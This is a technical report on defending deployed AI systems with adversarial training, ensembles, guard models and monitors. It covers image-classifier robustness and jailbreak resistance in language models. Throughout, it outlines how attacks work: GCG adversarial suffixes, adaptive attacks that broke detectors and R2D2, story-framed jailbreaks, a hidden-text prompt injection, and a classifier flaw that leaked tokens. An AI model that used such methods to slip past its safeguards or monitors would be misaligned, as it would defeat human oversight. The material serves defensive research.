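# Adversarial Training, Ensembles and Guard Models as Safeguards for Deployed AI Systems

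## Attacks on deployed models and where each safeguard sits

Developers use adversarial training, ensembles and guard models to protect AI systems from inputs designed to make them fail. In adversarial training, the developer trains a model on such inputs until it stops failing on them. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model, into a single decision. A guard model is a separate model that classifies a system's inputs or outputs as allowed or not.

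Most of the systems this report covers now run on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They also increasingly take actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending email. The model that serves the user is the primary model, and any model that screens its inputs, outputs, internal activations or actions is a secondary model.

### The path of a request

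When someone asks a company's chatbot to summarise a web page, the request first goes through an input check, parts of which can be crude. In an October 2025 overview of its safety work, OpenAI mentions blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files) alongside more elaborate automated systems. A guard model can also run at this point. It scores how likely the prompt is to be harmful, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses before the primary model starts.

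If the request passes, the primary model starts work. Adversarial training takes effect here, although it happened long before the request arrived. It changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model declines or ignores hostile instructions on its own. To summarise the page, the model must fetch it, which brings in text that the user did not write. A check on the user's prompt alone would miss anything hostile in that text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) notes that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 (the safety document that accompanies a model's release) covers tool interactions as well as user inputs and final outputs.

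At the next stage, the output check, a guard model has to judge unfinished text because chatbots display an answer while they are still producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design built at the AI company Anthropic, in which a classifier scores the response at every token and halts it once the score crosses a threshold. The code that stops the response also has to work correctly. During red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system in order to measure or improve it), one participant seemed to have beaten the safeguards because an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the content.

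The last safeguard is later review by monitors, which are secondary models or small classifiers that watch a system as it runs or check its record afterwards. OpenAI runs asynchronous monitoring for misalignment on GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model. This monitoring raises alerts about behaviour that departs from what people intended, without delaying the response. Such a check happens too late to stop the answer it examines, but the company can still ban the account or fix the weakness. Other monitors can intervene sooner, and OpenAI also describes monitoring for Astra that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

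A developer can use an ensemble at the primary model, for instance by running the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combining the answers, or at a check, by taking a vote among several classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues compare such layering to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but an attack has to get through all the slices. This works only if the layers fail on different inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) caution that detectors built on language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

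### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model misclassifies it or misbehaves. A standard example is a photograph of a cat with every pixel changed too slightly to see, which causes an image classifier to label it a toaster. The attacker supplies the input, and the victim is whoever relies on the label. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, the fake pages that fraudsters use to steal passwords. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had made them by cropping, masking and blurring images, without needing an optimisation algorithm.

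A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or set up to refuse. For example, a school might configure a mathematics tutor to give hints but never final answers, and a pupil might get the answer anyway by asking for a short story in which a character reads it out. The attacker is the user, and the victim is the school, whose rule no longer holds. In serious cases, the victim is whoever is harmed by what the user does with the help. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful requests in a domain. They reason that a dangerous project, such as making a chemical weapon, requires reliable answers to many different questions, so a jailbreak that works only once would not help a novice much.

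A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which turn the model against its user. A shop might put white text on a white background instructing any AI assistant to call its kettle the best on the market. A customer who asks an assistant to compare kettles then receives an advertisement. The attacker is a third party and the victim is the user, who has done nothing unusual. The kettle is harmless, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, list the leaking of private data, the deletion of files and unauthorised emails among the aims of such attacks. The weakness exists because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text. (Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and use "direct" for users who try to override the developer's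 instructions themselves.)

A company can close the account of someone who keeps attempting jailbreaks. This doesn't work against prompt injection, because the account in the company's logs belongs to the victim rather than the attacker.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated budget. The budget is essential because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Attackers who learn from their failures will have a higher chance.

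Evaluators must also decide whether an attack has succeeded. This is easy for an image classifier, because the label is either right or wrong. For a language model, they must judge whether free text is harmful, and researchers commonly give that task to another language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe three problems with this in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. An attack strong enough to fool the defence may also fool the judge. And a defence that rejects every output the same judge flags would get a perfect score by construction.

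The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a safeguard wrongly flags. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, a rate of 1% means 100,000 wrongly flagged requests a day. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flagged 0.05% of traffic, which would be 5,000 requests a day at that volume. The rate depends on where the developer sets the threshold, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. A guard model that blocks every input detects every attack, so a detection rate quoted without a false positive rate is close to meaningless.

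Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. In symbols, for a classifier *f*, an input *x* with true label *y*, and a distance measure *D*:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le \epsilon \,\right]$$

The limit ε might allow each pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. An input counts as correct only if no permitted alteration changes its label. Researchers usually can't check every alteration, so they run the best attack they have and report the accuracy that remains. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. Language models have no close counterpart to robust accuracy because, as Rando and colleagues observe, researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Researchers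 usually report attack success under a budget instead.

Ordinary accuracy is an average over inputs that nobody chose to cause errors, so it is a poor measure of worst-case performance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. But an attacker searches for the failure deliberately and can exploit it repeatedly once he finds it.

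### What the attacker can see and what the attacker knows

How hard it is to find an input that makes a model fail depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with full access to the weights ("white-box" access) can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use them to search for a failure. Anyone has this access to a model whose weights are public. An attacker with access only to scores sees the probabilities the model assigns to each input he sends, and can estimate the gradients by trial. The most restricted attacker sees only the final output. For a guard model, that output shows whether an input was blocked, but not how close it was to the blocking threshold.

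Attackers can fool image classifiers without access to the weights, and recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Automated search is harder for text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. One well-known algorithm takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 in all, to optimise a 20-token suffix, according to Nasr and colleagues. Skilled people routinely do better by creative trial and error.

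Developers can make attacks harder by hiding scores and limiting the number of queries. Withholding the weights helps less than it might seem to, because attacks often transfer between models. An attacker can train or download a substitute, develop attacks on it with full access, and try them on the target.

An attacker who has never seen a guard model's weights may still know exactly how it was built, because its developers published a paper. Security engineers follow a rule that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a defence must hold even when the attacker knows its design. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and allow the defender some secrets, provided that they are easy to replace after a leak and that nobody can extract them by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input qualify, but a single random vector added to every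 output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. By this standard, a guard model's weights are arguably a mediocre secret, since retraining takes time and a substitute model may be good enough for the attacker.

Companies do keep some details of their defences secret. Sharma and colleagues, for example, say that they omit certain details of their system to preserve its security. This is consistent with the rule as long as the case for the defence doesn't depend on those details staying secret. A defence should therefore be tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows or learns how it works and designs the attack against it.

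### How defences for image classifiers failed

Researchers learned to insist on testing defences against adaptive attackers after a series of embarrassing failures. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to construct adversarial examples for neural networks by following gradients. Researchers proposed many defences to make classifiers label these examples correctly, but most did not work. They then turned to detecting and rejecting adversarial examples, which seemed easier, much as guard models now do with prompts.

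Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors and defeated them all. One gave the classifier an extra category, "adversarial", and trained it on examples of attacks. On images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm on the network with the detector included. The attack succeeded every time, and the alterations to the images were only about 10% larger on average. Another design, the closest in structure to a guard model, used a separate network as the detector. They combined the classifier and detector into one function, attacked that, and again succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, these two detectors performed poorly even against attackers unaware of them, wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary images in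 order to catch 70% of attacks. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against a tailored attack, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The following year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. Their designers claimed that all nine withstood attackers with full access. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which left the adversarial examples in place but spoiled the gradient that attackers used to find them. Some defences, for example, passed the image through a step with no usable gradient, and others added randomness. An attacker could get around the first method by using a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient, and the second by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The paper's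 attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of them within the limits their designers had set for the attacker, though for some of these the figure leaves out adversarial training that the designers had proposed adding.

The claims made for Madry and colleagues' version of adversarial training held up. The trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, though this is far below the roughly 95% that an ordinary network reaches on unaltered images.

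Athalye and colleagues stress that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists. This asymmetry explains much of this record. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues therefore call tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", and Vassilev and colleagues also call for strong adaptive attacks in any evaluation. Language model researchers were slow to take this advice. Many tested their defences on fixed lists of old attack prompts, and when Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve such defences adaptively, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

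## Adversarial training as worst-case optimisation

The version of adversarial training that held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked it comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues kept the average but replaced each input with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce:

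$$\min_\theta \; \underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}} \Big[\, \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big], \qquad \mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an input (an image, as a list of pixel values) and *y* for its correct label. Each pair comes from 𝒟, the distribution of images the network might receive and their labels, and 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟. The attacker picks a perturbation δ from the permitted set 𝒮 and adds it to the image, and *L* is the resulting loss. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than the radius ε.

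The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimisation is training against that attack. If training brought the expression close to zero, the loss would be low for every permitted alteration of almost every image, and no attack within the radius would work on those images. This is a stronger aim than resisting a list of known attacks. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the guarantee depends on how closely the attack used in training approximates it.

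### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why tiny perturbations can change a model's output. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. A particular photograph of a cat scores +1. An attacker who may change each input by at most 0.1 lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 2, to −1, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat".

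Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by about 0.002 × √1000 ≈ 0.06, which is far too little to flip the decision, so testing with random noise would not reveal the problem.

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation moves each input by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (here 0.1 × 20 = 2). Adversarial training therefore favours classifiers for which this sum is small. A classifier with the same margin of 1 but a sum of 5 would lose only 0.5, so its decision would not change.

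Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in the direction that the gradient indicates:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on the linear explanation for the attack's success, because it found that networks are markedly less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. Many small shifts can still add up in a nonlinear network, but the gradient at the original image becomes a less reliable guide to the worst perturbation.

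### One step of training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking several short steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of the permitted range. (The attack climbs the loss, so it is really an ascent. The name comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.)

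For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the 255-step pixel scale, with seven attack steps of size 2. For each training batch, the program first perturbs every image randomly within the radius. At each attack step, it computes how the loss would change with each pixel and moves every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. A pixel that was 100 in the original image must stay between 92 and 108, so the projection resets a value of 109 to 108. After the seventh step, the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. It then attacks the next batch using the updated weights.

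It isn't obvious that this procedure solves the min-max problem. By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, the gradient at the inner maximum is the correct gradient for the outer problem. But the theorem requires an exact maximum and a smoother function than these networks compute. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

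They also checked whether PGD gets stuck at weak attacks. For each of five images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiment doesn't rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients don't lead to.

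Mądry and colleagues trained a network that scored 95.2% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a similar score of 44.04% for a network from the same paper under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Adversarial training failed on some smaller networks, which gave every image the same label.

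### Weak attacks and gradient masking

Training on a single-step attack saves time, and it is reasonable at small radii, where the loss is often close to linear and one step finds nearly the same examples as several. At larger radii, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD. The single-step attack produces such a narrow set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them.

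*SORA* (2026) describes "catastrophic overfitting", in which robustness to multi-step attacks drops to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while robustness to the single-step attack rises rapidly. A developer who measured only robustness to the single-step attack would wrongly conclude that training was going well.

This is gradient masking. The network lowers its training loss by distorting the gradient near each image, so that one step along it produces a harmless perturbation even though damaging ones still exist nearby. Defences that designers add on purpose can have the same effect, as Athalye and colleagues showed in their work on obfuscated gradients.

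Training on attacks computed in advance fails for a related reason. The attacks target the weak points of an earlier network, and once training has repaired those, they don't find the new ones. Ensemble adversarial training, which uses attacks on other networks, helps against transferred attacks, but Mądry and colleagues note that PGD with full access to the network still reliably beats it.

Wong and colleagues showed in 2020, however, that single-step training can avoid the collapse by starting from a random point. RobustBench lists their fast method at 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than a percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' method, with a smaller network. The fix is not fully reliable, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still treats the problem as a current weakness of fast methods.

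Masking also misleads people who compare defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) accepts only defences that have usable gradients and classify images without randomness or an optimisation loop, because other designs often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. (It makes an exception in principle for designs with proofs, such as randomised smoothing.) Some masking still gets through. In three cases, an added component seemed to raise a network's robust accuracy, but under the best attacks known the network was less robust than before. A component called MeanSparse seemed to lift the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%, until a tailored attack cut the figure to 73.10%. On another network, it raised 71.07% to an apparent 72.08%, but the real figure was at most 68.94%. A "neural ODE" block seemed to lift a third network from 66.56% to 71.28%,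 but the figure later fell to 64.20%.

### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with normally trained networks. When the architectures were identical, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average difference was 14 points on CIFAR-100, which has small images like CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. The gap to the best normally trained network of any design is wider, at 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, though part of that comes from better architectures and more training data.

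A developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the training objective in two:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, *p*θ(*x*) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far an attacker can shift those probabilities by altering the image within the radius. The second term does not use the correct label and penalises only instability. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it makes the network's predictions more stable but less accurate on unaltered images.

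RobustBench lists TRADES and Mądry and colleagues' method on the same architecture. TRADES scores 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' method scores 87.14% and 44.04%. TRADES is therefore about 2 points less accurate on clean inputs and 9 points more accurate under attack, though its radius is very slightly smaller. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports another loss function that beat TRADES on both measures on CIFAR-100 with the same network, by 2.54 points clean and 1.12 points robust.

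Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent, and that no training method could remove it. They constructed a task in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label, say, 95% of the time, while many weak features are mostly noise but lean slightly towards the label. If there are 1,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.095 in the label's direction, any one of them predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their mean matches the label 99.9% of the time.

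An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.19 can make each weak feature lean the wrong way by 0.095, and the classifier that relied on their mean is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate under attack, because a shift of 0.19 can't turn +1 into −1, but it can't exceed 95% on clean data either. Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this task faces a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With these numbers, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy could have at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data or computing power the developer had.

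The proof is sound, so the dispute is over whether photographs, like the constructed task, contain many features that are useful for classification but that an attacker can reverse within the radius. Pang and colleagues replied in 2022, in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, that the usual objective creates part of the conflict because it demands the same answer everywhere within the radius, even where the correct answer should change gradually. They proposed that a network's output should instead match the true label probabilities at each point. Their network reached 89.01% clean accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy on RobustBench, which was good for the time but did not close the gap between the two.

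The leaderboard's history is a stronger reply, in my view of the evidence the only one with real force against the practical claim.

Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen together, from 87% and 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 94% and 74% for the current leader, so the early networks were far from any unavoidable limit. When network size and training data are fixed, making a network more robust still tends to lower its clean accuracy, and nobody has shown how small that loss can become.

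### Computation, data and the choice of radius

Every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with ten steps, the usual number for CIFAR-10, takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Developers use fewer steps for larger images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, describes robust ImageNet classifiers trained with only three. Once trained, the network takes no more compute to run than any other of its size.

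Adversarial training also needs much more data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes "robust overfitting", in which robustness on new images declines while the training loss keeps improving. The decline is gradual, unlike in catastrophic overfitting. The most effective remedy so far is to train on synthetic images from an image generator. On RobustBench, one architecture scores 57.14% with the standard training set, 65.87% with additional images and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic ones, although the training recipes also differ in other ways.

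Adversarial training protects against one kind of change. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits lost accuracy sharply when attacks slightly exceeded the radius used in training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that leading models remain vulnerable to shifted and rotated images, which a limit on pixel changes doesn't cover. Robust training can also reduce accuracy on altered images. On 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three robust ones, though adversarial training helped on average across the many types of corruption they tested.

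A developer can't choose a very large radius just to be safe. If every pixel may change by more than half its range, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier could recover the label.

### Current results and the limits of scale

In spring 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The leading ImageNet entry used a training method called MIMIR.

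| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ordinary networks in the table are modest, so the loss of clean accuracy looks smaller than it is. Attacks still lower accuracy by about 20 points on the best CIFAR-10 network and 19 on the best ImageNet network. Progress on the leaderboard has also slowed, with Bunzel finding no entry newer than 2024. Researchers continue to publish improvements elsewhere. Huang and colleagues, for example, report consistent gains on both datasets from using an image generator's internal representations as well as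 its images.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more computing power would go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas for the loss. With perfect synthetic data, these reduce to

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but *E* remains. It corresponds to robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialised chips of the time. Their own record-setting network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the trend about a billionfold and deserves caution.

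They then looked for the cause of the remaining 10%. Three team members examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 of the misclassified images as invalid because the attack had blurred away the original object or produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding those 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

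Three judges from the same laboratory are a small sample, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people. Still, the invalid images show that limiting pixel changes does not reliably keep a picture looking the same to a person, even when it is only 32 pixels wide. Text has no comparable limit, so adversarial training of language models needs a different definition of the attack.

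## Adversarial training of language models

Projected gradient descent doesn't work directly on a prompt, because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and there are no valid values between them. An attacker can use the gradient to find token swaps that might help, but then has to test them. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known algorithm of this kind, does this over many rounds to build a suffix that makes a model comply with a harmful request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip, to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, one chip needs about two weeks to produce a thousand attacks, and they become less effective as training changes the model.

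Because a jailbreak can also be of any length and in any language, researchers in practice define the permitted set by the attack they have chosen: it contains whatever prompts that attack can build. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the resulting objective, which in simplified notation is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{B}(x)} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\hat{x})\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[L_{\text{util}}(\theta,u,v)\big]$$

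Here *x* is a harmful request and 𝓑(*x*) is the set of prompts that the attack can make from it. The adversarial loss is low when the model responds harmlessly. The second term trains the model on ordinary prompts *u* with good answers *v*, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, a model that refused every request would score perfectly.

### Refusal training on collected attacks

The simplest variant does without the inner maximisation. The developer collects attacks from red-teamers and from real traffic, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to make that refusal more likely:

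$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid \hat{x})$$

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and earns a reward for those that resist the attack.

Training of this kind helps. Among the open-weight models that Mazeika and colleagues tested against 18 attack methods, the two with the lowest average attack success rates were smaller versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had gone through extensive safety training. But GCG succeeded against them about 30% of the time, and every model in the comparison did badly against at least one attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) attributes the weakness to the limited size of the attack collections, because a model soon overfits to the patterns in them and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Training image classifiers on attacks computed in advance fails in much the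 same way.

### R2D2 and its pool of live attacks

Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), runs GCG inside the training loop. It avoids the 20-minute wait by continuing old attacks where possible instead of starting from scratch. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step it draws eight of them, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

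Each attack aims at a target string *t*, the opening of a compliant answer. R2D2 adds up three losses:

$$L = \underbrace{-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid \hat{x})\big)}_{\text{away}} \; \underbrace{-\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid \hat{x})}_{\text{toward}} \; + \; L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The "away" loss penalises the model for giving the target string a high probability. The loss is 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and about 0.01 when it is 0.01. The "toward" loss rewards a fixed refusal, and the last term is ordinary training on harmless conversations. The run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours. Computing its 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours.

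GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time. The model also resisted all the other attacks better than a comparable model without R2D2, though the gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as those that use another language model to rewrite the request in fluent prose. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of 10, the model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model with ordinary training. The loss is modest, but MT-Bench does not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

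*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* describes an attack that later overcame R2D2's robustness, succeeding on every request tested, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack combined a prompt template suited to the target with a random search over a suffix, guided by the model's next-token probabilities. R2D2 was especially sensitive to prompts containing worked examples, which GCG never produces.

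### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before it does anything else. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts even though tokens can't, so Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the attack there. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the inner problem becomes

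$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta,\; \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta\big)$$

where 𝓔(*x*) is the list of embeddings for the request and δ adds a small vector to each. This is nearly the image problem again, and a few steps of projected gradient descent solve it well enough. The cost falls by orders of magnitude. As in R2D2, a second loss on ordinary data keeps the model useful. A variant called CAPO needs no such data, because it trains the model to prefer a safe answer over a harmful one while the embeddings are under attack.

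Most perturbed embeddings match no token, so no user could type them. Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless found that the robustness carried over to attacks made of real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offers a theoretical explanation and derives from it an extra penalty that improves the method. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work by Fu and colleagues, who found that training on adversarial suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer suffixes. That result covers suffixes, but a jailbreak that recasts the request as a story changes nearly every token and is not guaranteed to fall within ε of anything seen in training. MixAT, a 2025 method, addresses this by mixing some real-text attacks into continuous training, with a similar running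 time.

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, perturbs the model further in. If *h* is the part of the network up to some middle layer and *g* is the rest, the attacker adds δ to the activations between them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Middle layers represent more abstract properties of the text than embeddings do, so a small perturbation there may trigger a failure for which nobody has yet found an input. Training can then remove that failure in advance. Casper and colleagues reported that this method usually beat ordinary adversarial training on both unfamiliar attacks and clean data. Sheshadri and colleagues later designed the perturbation to produce specific harmful answers and outperformed R2D2 with far less computation.

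### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues dropped the search for attacks altogether in 2024. They reasoned that a model has to represent harmful content internally in order to produce it, whatever prompt led it there. Their circuit breakers change those representations. Let *h*₀ be the activations of the original model and *h*θ those of the model in training:

$$L = c_s \max\big(0,\; \cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}),\, h_0(x_{\text{harm}}))\big) + c_r\,\big\| h_\theta(x_{\text{ok}}) - h_0(x_{\text{ok}})\big\|$$

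The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term pushes the cosine between the new and old activations on harmful text down to 0, after which the model usually produces nonsense. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text as they were. During training, the weights *c*ₛ and *c*ᵣ shift the emphasis from the first term to the second.

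The method can't overfit to one attack algorithm because its training data contain harmful answers but no attacks. Zou and colleagues reported that it greatly reduced compliance across many attacks and barely changed results on tests of ordinary ability. Nasr and colleagues later broke the defence with adaptive attacks.

### Training models to ignore instructions in data

A model should respond to a prompt injection by ignoring the injected instruction and continuing the user's task, not by refusing. Someone who asks for a summary of her unread email still wants the summary when one of the messages contains a hostile instruction, so the model has to keep reading the text around that instruction.

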